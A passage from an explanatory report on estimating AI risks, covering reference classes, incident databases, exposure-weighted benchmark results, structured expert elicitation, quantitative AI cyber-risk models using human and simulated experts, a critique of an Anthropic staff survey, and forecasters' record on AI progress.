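The typical rail overrun halved, but the uplift needed for 80% certainty rose for all three project types. A road budget with the old 32% uplift had less than an 80% chance of being enough, according to the newer figures.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on large British public projects fell from 38% before the method became mandatory to 5% afterwards. Of 39 later transport projects, 62% finished within budgets that planners had set to have a 50% chance of being enough. In a comparison group of 68 American projects planned without the method, 53% finished within budgets meant to have a 70% chance. This is decent evidence that British budgets became more realistic, but it is weaker than it looks because the 38% came from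 an older study of 50 public projects of several kinds, and the later sample left out cancelled projects. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included contingency allowances, so larger allowances would shrink the overruns without making the projects cheaper. Individual forecasts remained poor, with final costs ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method corrected the average without identifying which projects would go wrong, much as Ann did in the example of the 100 software changes.

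Critics also object to the choice of class. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports that two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, argue that Flyvbjerg's original 258 projects, from 20 countries and most of a century, were neither representative nor comparable. They cite a study of 836 Australian projects in which 66% finished on or under budget. Flyvbjerg replied that the original paper had already described the sample as probably unrepresentative, that a later sample of 2,062 projects gave similar results, and that the method beats the alternatives on average. The Australian figures are compatible with the method, since a planner in Australia could use those 836 projects as the class, but they suggest that a planner there who used the worldwide uplifts would set aside too much. When reserves are large, contractors may also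 spend whatever is available, and planners may lower their first estimates if they know that someone will raise them.

### One case, many classes

The Australian planner faces what philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes how one event can be classified in various ways, and how its probability can change with the classification. The electricity supplier's launch belongs both to the manager's class of 40 companies, with a withdrawal rate of 15%, and to the eight that allowed refunds, with a rate of 38%, and both rates are calculated correctly.

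Narrow classes contain few cases, so choosing the narrowest one doesn't solve the problem. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 9% to 76% with three withdrawals out of eight, and from about 6% to 30% with six out of 40. A common compromise is to pull the narrow rate towards the broad one. If the manager adds ten imaginary cases at the broad rate of 15%, the estimate becomes (3 + 1.5) / (8 + 10), or 25%. Choosing ten rather than five or 50 is a judgement about how much refunds matter.

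Narrowing a class can also move different parts of the forecast in opposite directions. In the 2020 transport data, the median overrun was 19% for all 355 rail projects and 12% for the 18 British ones, but the uplift needed for 80% certainty was 60% for all projects and 68% for the British ones. A British planner who switched to the local class would expect a smaller overrun on a typical project and a larger one on a bad project, based on only 18 cases.

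Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects the other main interpretations, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. The supplier's security engineers may say that their 5% only expresses what they believe, but they still need a reason to base that belief on one set of past cases rather than another. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, though this does not settle the probability in any single case. A company that launches hundreds of models could check which classes gave good forecasts, but a company launching its first model has no past forecasts to check.

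*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that choosing a class "involves both art and science". A manager who wants to launch can abuse this latitude by quoting the 15% and omitting the 38%. The best protection is to choose the classes before looking at their rates and then report the result for each.

### Shuttle losses and damaged reactor cores

Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman described this disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the accident. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

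The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right and about one in a million if the managers' was. Two losses are too few to determine the rate precisely, but the plausible range, roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, is far above the managers' 1 in 100,000.

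A better estimate could have been made before the losses. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as Shuttle boosters, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 100 meant about one failure in 50 flights. NASA officials objected that the rockets in this class carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A crewed spacecraft may well belong in its own class, but the officials had no failure rate for that class. A booster destroyed one Shuttle in 135 flights, so the estimate of one in 50 flights was too high by a factor of about 2.7, while the managers' figure for the whole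 vehicle was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

With the Shuttle's main engines, the question was instead how much weight to give old failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half. Counting all 16 would have ignored the repairs, while counting none would have assumed that every repair had worked and no new fault remained. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. One engine would take 500 missions to run that long, so his guess implied at least a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission. Assessors who use earlier AI models as the reference class for a new one must also decide how much weight to give the earlier models' failures.

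Nuclear engineers have often had to calculate accident rates before they had accidents to count. The Rasmussen report of the 1970s combined failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts of two American reactors, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one such accident. Three major ones have happened, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and they melted five cores. The observed rate is one in about 7,000 reactor-years counting accidents, or one in 4,000 counting cores. Including partial melting at early and experimental reactors would make the rate higher.

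The calculation was probably too optimistic, but the accident record doesn't prove it. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. Five independent core meltdowns would be much less likely, but a single tsunami led to three of the five. The Rasmussen report also did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the calculated rate gave a 22% chance of at least one in that time.

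### Incident databases

AI has no public equivalent of flights or reactor-years, but it has public lists of things that went wrong. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors combine reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated. Its software searches news stories and sorts the events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

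Both depend heavily on the press. What they count is roughly

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

A count of reported AI incidents isn't enough to calculate their base rate, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and what share of incidents get reported. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Between late 2023 and late 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million to 300 million, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half. That ratio is also a poor measure of risk, because many incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether journalists reported a larger share of incidents in the second year.

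That share surely varies a lot. A famous company's chatbot insulting a customer is newsworthy, while an applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring model may never learn that a model was involved. Failures also stop being news once they become familiar, so the number of reported cases of a common harm can fall while the harm grows.

The same bias can affect a reference class you compile yourself. Suppose the supplier's manager found those 40 companies by searching the news, and another 160 had launched models that got no news coverage and were not withdrawn. The withdrawal rate would then be six in 200, or 3%, instead of 15%.

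American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, but compulsory reporting removes only part of the problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe one crash, and some companies learn more about their crashes than others do. A company whose cars send back detailed data could therefore look more dangerous than one that hears about fewer of its crashes. Companies that drive more also have more chances to crash. California's counts of disengagements (moments when a test car's self-driving system hands over control or a human takes over) have a further weakness, because each company chooses its own routes and ways of testing.

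Dividing crashes by miles is a large improvement, and one study that Lin and colleagues cite did so for 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless service. But the human drivers used for comparison must have driven in similar places, on similar roads and in similar conditions. Lin and colleagues propose that, before interpreting any operating data, evaluators write an "evaluation contract" that states what they are measuring, the exposure, the conditions, how the data arise and the comparison group. The operator usually holds the best exposure data and has a stake in the result, so outsiders need to be able to check the work.

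Incident lists are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case disproves a claim that a type of failure never happens, and the number of genuine cases on a list is a minimum for how many have occurred. A developer's own logs are better for estimating frequencies because they record use as well as failures, so the last model's misbehaviour rate can serve as a base rate for the next. Neither source contains an AI catastrophe, and some people conclude that forecasters have no reference class for one.

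### Benchmark failures and real exposure

Safety benchmarks have an exact denominator, the number of test prompts, but those prompts are not a sample of real use. Yu and colleagues object that many benchmark designers present the share of failures as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Most also report a single figure without a confidence interval, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity. They would rather call the share of failures an "observed frequency" and multiply it by how common requests like the test prompts are in real use.

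The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the frequency of each kind of request comes from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 queries | Unrefused per 100,000, recalculated | Unrefused per 100,000, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1.1 | About 1 |
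| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 6.9 | About 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 | About 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 | About 120 |

The last two published results match the formula only if the request frequencies for violence and sexual content are swapped, so one of the two columns probably contains a mistake. This affects which category comes out worst, but not the main point, which is that the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, while the most common type of unrefused request is at least 800 times as common as the rarest.

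The correction brings a benchmark closer to a base rate, but it assumes that WildChat's users resemble the model's own users and that the model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses the benchmark's. The second assumption is doubtful if the benchmark's prompts are unusually hard or unusually obvious. Not every unrefused request is harmful, either. For example, a novelist's question about a murder may count as violence.

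Yu and colleagues convert a failure rate into an expected cost for copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the relevant test prompts. They multiply this by the share of queries that resemble attempts to get round a model's rules (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. This gives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year. They offer it only as an order of magnitude, and an error in any of the five factors changes the estimate proportionally.

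A figure weighted by exposure can also be the wrong one for a reader's decision. In a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mainly because they assume that OpenAI's platform accounts for 59% of use and Anthropic's for 3%. That estimate helps a health official decide where better answers would reach the most teenagers. For a parent choosing between the two chatbots, the failure rate is more relevant, and it was the same for both.

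## Structured expert judgement

The electricity supplier's manager has no base rate for a large data leak, only the security engineers' estimate of 2% to 10%. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities like these from experts and combining them. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI models.

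### The trouble with informal opinion

If the manager asks around, one engineer may be thinking of any leak and another of a leak of thousands of accounts. Junior staff may repeat what a senior colleague said. Few will say how unsure they are, and a manager who wants to launch can keep asking until somebody gives a low estimate.

Asking only the most respected people doesn't help much. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six expert panels in which members' ratings of one another were related to years of experience and publication records, but not to how well each member answered questions with known answers. They also examined 33 elicitation studies in which established experts gave ranges for 7 to 17 quantities from their own fields. Only 87 of the experts were plausibly calibrated, while 233 did so badly that a calibrated expert would have had less than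 a 5% chance of doing as badly. For about a third, that chance was below one in 10,000.

Averaging many experts' best guesses is also unreliable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that a few guesses were wrong by enormous amounts. Simulations showed that an average of such guesses may never converge on a stable value, however many experts contribute.

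### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed with two colleagues in 1988 that experts should earn their influence by answering test questions. The procedure, known as the classical model, has five steps:

1. Analysts write the target questions they need answered and about ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts know them or soon will.
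2. For every question, each expert separately gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest.
3. Analysts score each expert's answers to the calibration questions for statistical accuracy and for information.
4. They multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weight the rest in proportion to the product.
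5. They average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions using those weights, and score the combined answers on the calibration questions too.

Statistical accuracy is a measure of calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges are right has a 7% chance of seeing three or more of ten true values fall outside them, and only a 0.2% chance of seeing five or more. Cooke's score applies the same idea to the four bands that the expert's three values create, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With n questions, analysts calculate

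2n × Σ s ln(s/p),

where p is the expected share in a band, s is the observed share, and the sum runs over the four bands. They then look up how often a calibrated expert would get a result at least that large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the accuracy score.

The information score measures how narrowly an expert concentrates probability, compared with a flat spread over all the values under consideration. Within a panel, it typically varies by a factor of about three, while the calibration score varies by factors of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

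### Three experts and a data leak

Suppose the supplier asks three security experts how many customer records attackers will extract through the chat window in the first year. The last column shows the probability that each expert's distribution gives to a large leak, defined as more than 10,000 records. Each expert has also answered ten calibration questions.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of a large leak |
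|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 57% | 8% |
| Eve | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 43% | 3% |
| Fay | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.1% |

Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined answers the best score. Here it excludes Fay, who gave the narrowest ranges and missed five of the ten values. The weighted chance of a large leak is 0.57 × 8% + 0.43 × 3%, or 5.8%, while a plain average of the three experts would be 3.7%. The launch stops being worthwhile at 5%, so the weights change the decision.

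A single calibration question can reverse this change. Dan's record differs from Eve's by one answer. If Dan had done as badly as Eve on that question, Dan's weight would fall to 33% and the combined estimate to 4.7%. Ten questions are enough to identify an expert as poorly calibrated as Fay, but too few to reliably distinguish Dan from Eve.

Real panels can be even more lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe a study of how invasive species affect the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. The weighted and unweighted panels gave similar middle estimates, but the unweighted panel's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

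### Agreement and discussion

The Sheffield method, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, aims for one distribution that the whole group can accept. Working alone, each expert first writes down a plausible range, a middle value and the quartiles. A facilitator turns these into curves and shows them to everyone. The experts then explain their reasons, and the group works out what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a distribution to that answer, tells the group what it implies, and lets them revise it.

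Discussion can bring out facts that a weighted average would leave out. Fay may know of an access control that blocks bulk requests, and Dan may know how attackers have bypassed it elsewhere. But a convincing expert can persuade the group to accept a wrong answer, and without calibration questions nobody would find out that Fay's ranges are far too narrow.

The IDEA protocol keeps the discussion but drops the need to agree. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

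1. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
3. Each makes a second private estimate.
4. Analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. Analysts can then adjust the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, suppose an expert's best guess is 3%, with 60% confidence in a range of 2% to 6%. A simple conversion to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 1.5% to 7.5%.

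IDEA is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback. Analysts can add Cooke's calibration questions to IDEA.

### Five reactors and a volcano

The Rasmussen report was the first attempt to standardize the use of expert judgement, and it revealed large differences between experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 successor, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Reviewers had criticized the 1987 draft for the way it used experts, so the Commission started again with a more formal process. Panels of specialists considered questions that data and computer models could not settle, such as how a containment building would behave after the core melted. The specialists received training in probability, studied the evidence and met to discuss it. Analysts then interviewed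 each of them separately and weighted their judgements equally.

This process left a record that outsiders could inspect, which was an improvement, but it didn't show that the experts were right. NUREG-1150's average estimates of the yearly chance of core damage from faults inside the plant ranged from a few in a million at one plant to a few in 10,000 at another. Even at the higher rate, one reactor would have to run for thousands of years before core damage became likely.

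Scientists used Cooke's model to advise the authorities on the Caribbean island of Montserrat about the danger from the Soufrière Hills volcano, which began erupting in 1995. Many of their questions concerned the following months, so they could learn the answers and revisit similar questions later. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, say the programme has produced a wealth of data on expert performance. They leave it out of their comparison of methods because the same people served on successive panels, so the results are not independent. For AI, Montserrat is more useful as an example of how to organise the work, with a standing panel that regularly answers short-range questions and keeps a record of its scores.

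### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the calibration questions used to set the weights. This test favours performance weights, since analysts had chosen them to do well on those same questions. A fair test needs new questions, but the answers to the target questions are rarely known, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the others.

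Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time. They did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts would get equal weights based on how well they predicted the tosses. If one tail is removed, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, so their combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The objection is sound for this example, but the example also illustrates the critics' worry that the weights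 can depend heavily on a single answer.

Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of statistical accuracy and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. On the test questions, their statistical accuracy was only about 75% of that of equal weights, but they scored higher overall because their answers were about twice as informative. In one study, on San Diego, performance weights did worse no matter how many questions were used to set them.

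For safety decisions, this makes equal weights more attractive than the 26 wins suggest. A range that is too narrow can leave out a disastrous outcome, while one that is too wide usually leads only to extra spending or delay. The tests are also weak, since a study with ten questions leaves just two for testing. Cooke, who invented the method, also co-wrote much of the research in its favour. Calibration questions are still worth asking, because they show whether anyone on the panel can be relied on. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert was plausibly calibrated.

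How analysts average experts' answers may matter more than how they weight the experts. If one expert gives a range of 1 to 3 and another gives 7 to 9, averaging the endpoints produces 4 to 6, which both consider unlikely. Averaging the full distributions keeps both possibilities. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) reports that averaging endpoints gave results too poorly calibrated to pass a standard test in 18 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which covers 530 experts, reports that averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved predictions by 46% over averaging their medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came from using the full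 distributions.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

A benchmark can show that a model solves a hacking puzzle, but not how much damage criminals could do with that model. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to link the two for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into the systems of a large American company and must create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

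The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, each labelled with the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest challenge a model could reliably solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

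Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven, who had misread the question. They concluded from the remaining answers that the models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%.

These ranges don't show that the two discussion groups disagreed. For the hardest challenge, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and 38% and 38% in the other. No one gave an estimate near the average of 58%. The first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second argued that the challenges are tidy, isolated problems, while real malware has to work in messy systems. Each group had discussed the four easier challenges first, and one member of the second group wrote that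 the discussion had changed the basis for their answer. The five estimates are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five.

The experts also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the challenges came in order of difficulty. The pilot's clearest result is that the experts disagreed, mainly over whether a high score on such challenges means much outside the test. More challenges of the same kind can't settle that question. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that measure how much a model helps people with realistic tasks.

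### A full risk model, with simulated experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the idea in December 2025 from one step to whole attacks. They choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate every part without AI, select benchmarks, ask experts how each part changes as models get better at the benchmarks, and combine the answers by simulation. The basic sum is

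expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step, estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but it shows only that he could spot planted errors.

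A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business, nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, led the discussion between the rounds.

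Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others and some hardly did. This check doesn't test calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

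Nine scenarios would require thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They prompted each simulated expert to analyse the benchmark task, give a plausible range, check for overconfidence and then give a final estimate.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low even if the chance of success were right. Some of the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

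The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model played all five. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the instructions implied this could not happen. In two of the nine scenarios, total estimated risk fell below the baseline when attackers used current AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow ones and so lowered the average.

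Other checks went better. Estimates rose with task difficulty, changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger, and changed little when a different benchmark measured similar skills. One human expert also checked all the simulated values for implausible ones. These checks test consistency and agreement with people, but none compares an estimate with what later happened. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

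Demand for simulated experts will probably grow, because few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites recent findings that simulated experts' risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known values. It calls these findings promising and recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process too. But a high correlation isn't enough for a decision on release, because estimates that are all ten times too low still correlate perfectly with the right ones.

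### Known answers for harms without a history

Cooke's method needs questions with answers, so for harms that have never happened, analysts test experts on related quantities. The Great Lakes panel estimated what fishing would have been worth if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species, which nobody can observe. Its calibration questions were about fishing and wildlife statistics that government agencies had yet to publish. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a study of future price changes, the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field.

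An AI developer could ask its experts to predict unpublished test results, how many planted security flaws a hired attack team will find with an AI model's help, or how much an AI model will improve novices' performance in an experiment. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions for experiments with novices before the results are known. They also suggest comparing their risk models with the records of companies that track cyberattacks. One of their scenarios predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data, measured per criminal group, once AI models can solve all of the BountyBench benchmark. Because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time, a rise in attacks would not show which AI model, if any, had caused it.

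These questions cover the early, common steps of a disaster much better than the final steps. An expert can build a record on how often fake emails fool employees, but not on how often an attack shuts down a country's power grid. Splitting the disaster into steps at least shows which numbers come from people with a relevant record. Colson and Cooke also repeat a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The number of people who will try to misuse a model is such an outcome, and the ransomware panel disagreed most about this kind of quantity.

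### A staff survey as safety evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument relied mainly on a less structured survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its supporting software.

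In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which points out that the lowest answer available to surveyed employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 0.1% would therefore have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. METR recommends surveying more people and either adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

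The wording may also have pushed answers down. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge such things well in any case. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

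Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Clearing up misunderstandings is good practice, but IDEA's step for doing so includes every expert, whereas Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. Any misunderstanding that had made an answer too low would therefore have gone uncorrected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

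Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a no. Fifteen employees were actually below 50%, and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. By then, METR also had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence from public use when it released the model.

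## How well forecasters have predicted AI evaluation results and risks

Anthropic's survey drew on what its employees knew about one model. A developer could instead ask people who have already forecast well on other subjects. The case for relying on them has four steps:

1. Some people forecast short-run events well, through skill and not just luck.
2. The same skill works on questions about AI.
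3. It also works on harms that are rare and perhaps decades away.
4. These people's estimates of such harms should therefore guide decisions about AI systems.

The evidence is strong for short-run events, mixed for AI, and very thin for rare and distant harms.

### Skill that lasts from year to year

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university teams made forecasts on hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. It beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently measured by Brier score (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the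 Good Judgment Project*).

Each year the project named its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and grouped them in teams. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, whereas only about one in 50 would have if they had got there by luck. Across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, compared with near zero if accuracy were pure luck.

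Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cite a comparison in which superforecasters did about 30% better than American intelligence analysts on the same questions. They also gave superforecasters laboratory tasks, including base-rate problems like the one about the supplier's monitor, and the superforecasters tied with or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. This is some evidence that good judgement is a general skill, though many of these problems have answers that anyone can calculate. Teamwork may also explain part of the superforecasters' lasting success, because their teams shared more information and reviewed mistakes more thoroughly than ordinary teams.

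Training in probability made volunteers 6% to 11% more accurate each year, as Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The project also improved accuracy by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushing the average away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. The reasoning is that forecasters with different evidence can together justify more confidence than any of them has alone. For a rare disaster, the same adjustment would push a low probability closer to zero. Mellers and colleagues warn that this can be harmful when past base rates are "deceptively calm".

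The tournament's questions limit what a superforecaster's record can show. Most resolved within a year, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Someone could therefore become a superforecaster without showing that they could tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Kokotajlo adds that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five years or more.

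### Predicting test scores

Superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion (Hadshar). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. Four of the results concerned AI progress, three on tests of language models and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

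These four failures are correlated, because if AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat their expectations on most tests at once. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers see the misses as one big correlated error and expect forecasts of AI to improve. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, which works well in most fields, works badly for AI.

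Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public. The group recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, compared the median forecasts with what happened.

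| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

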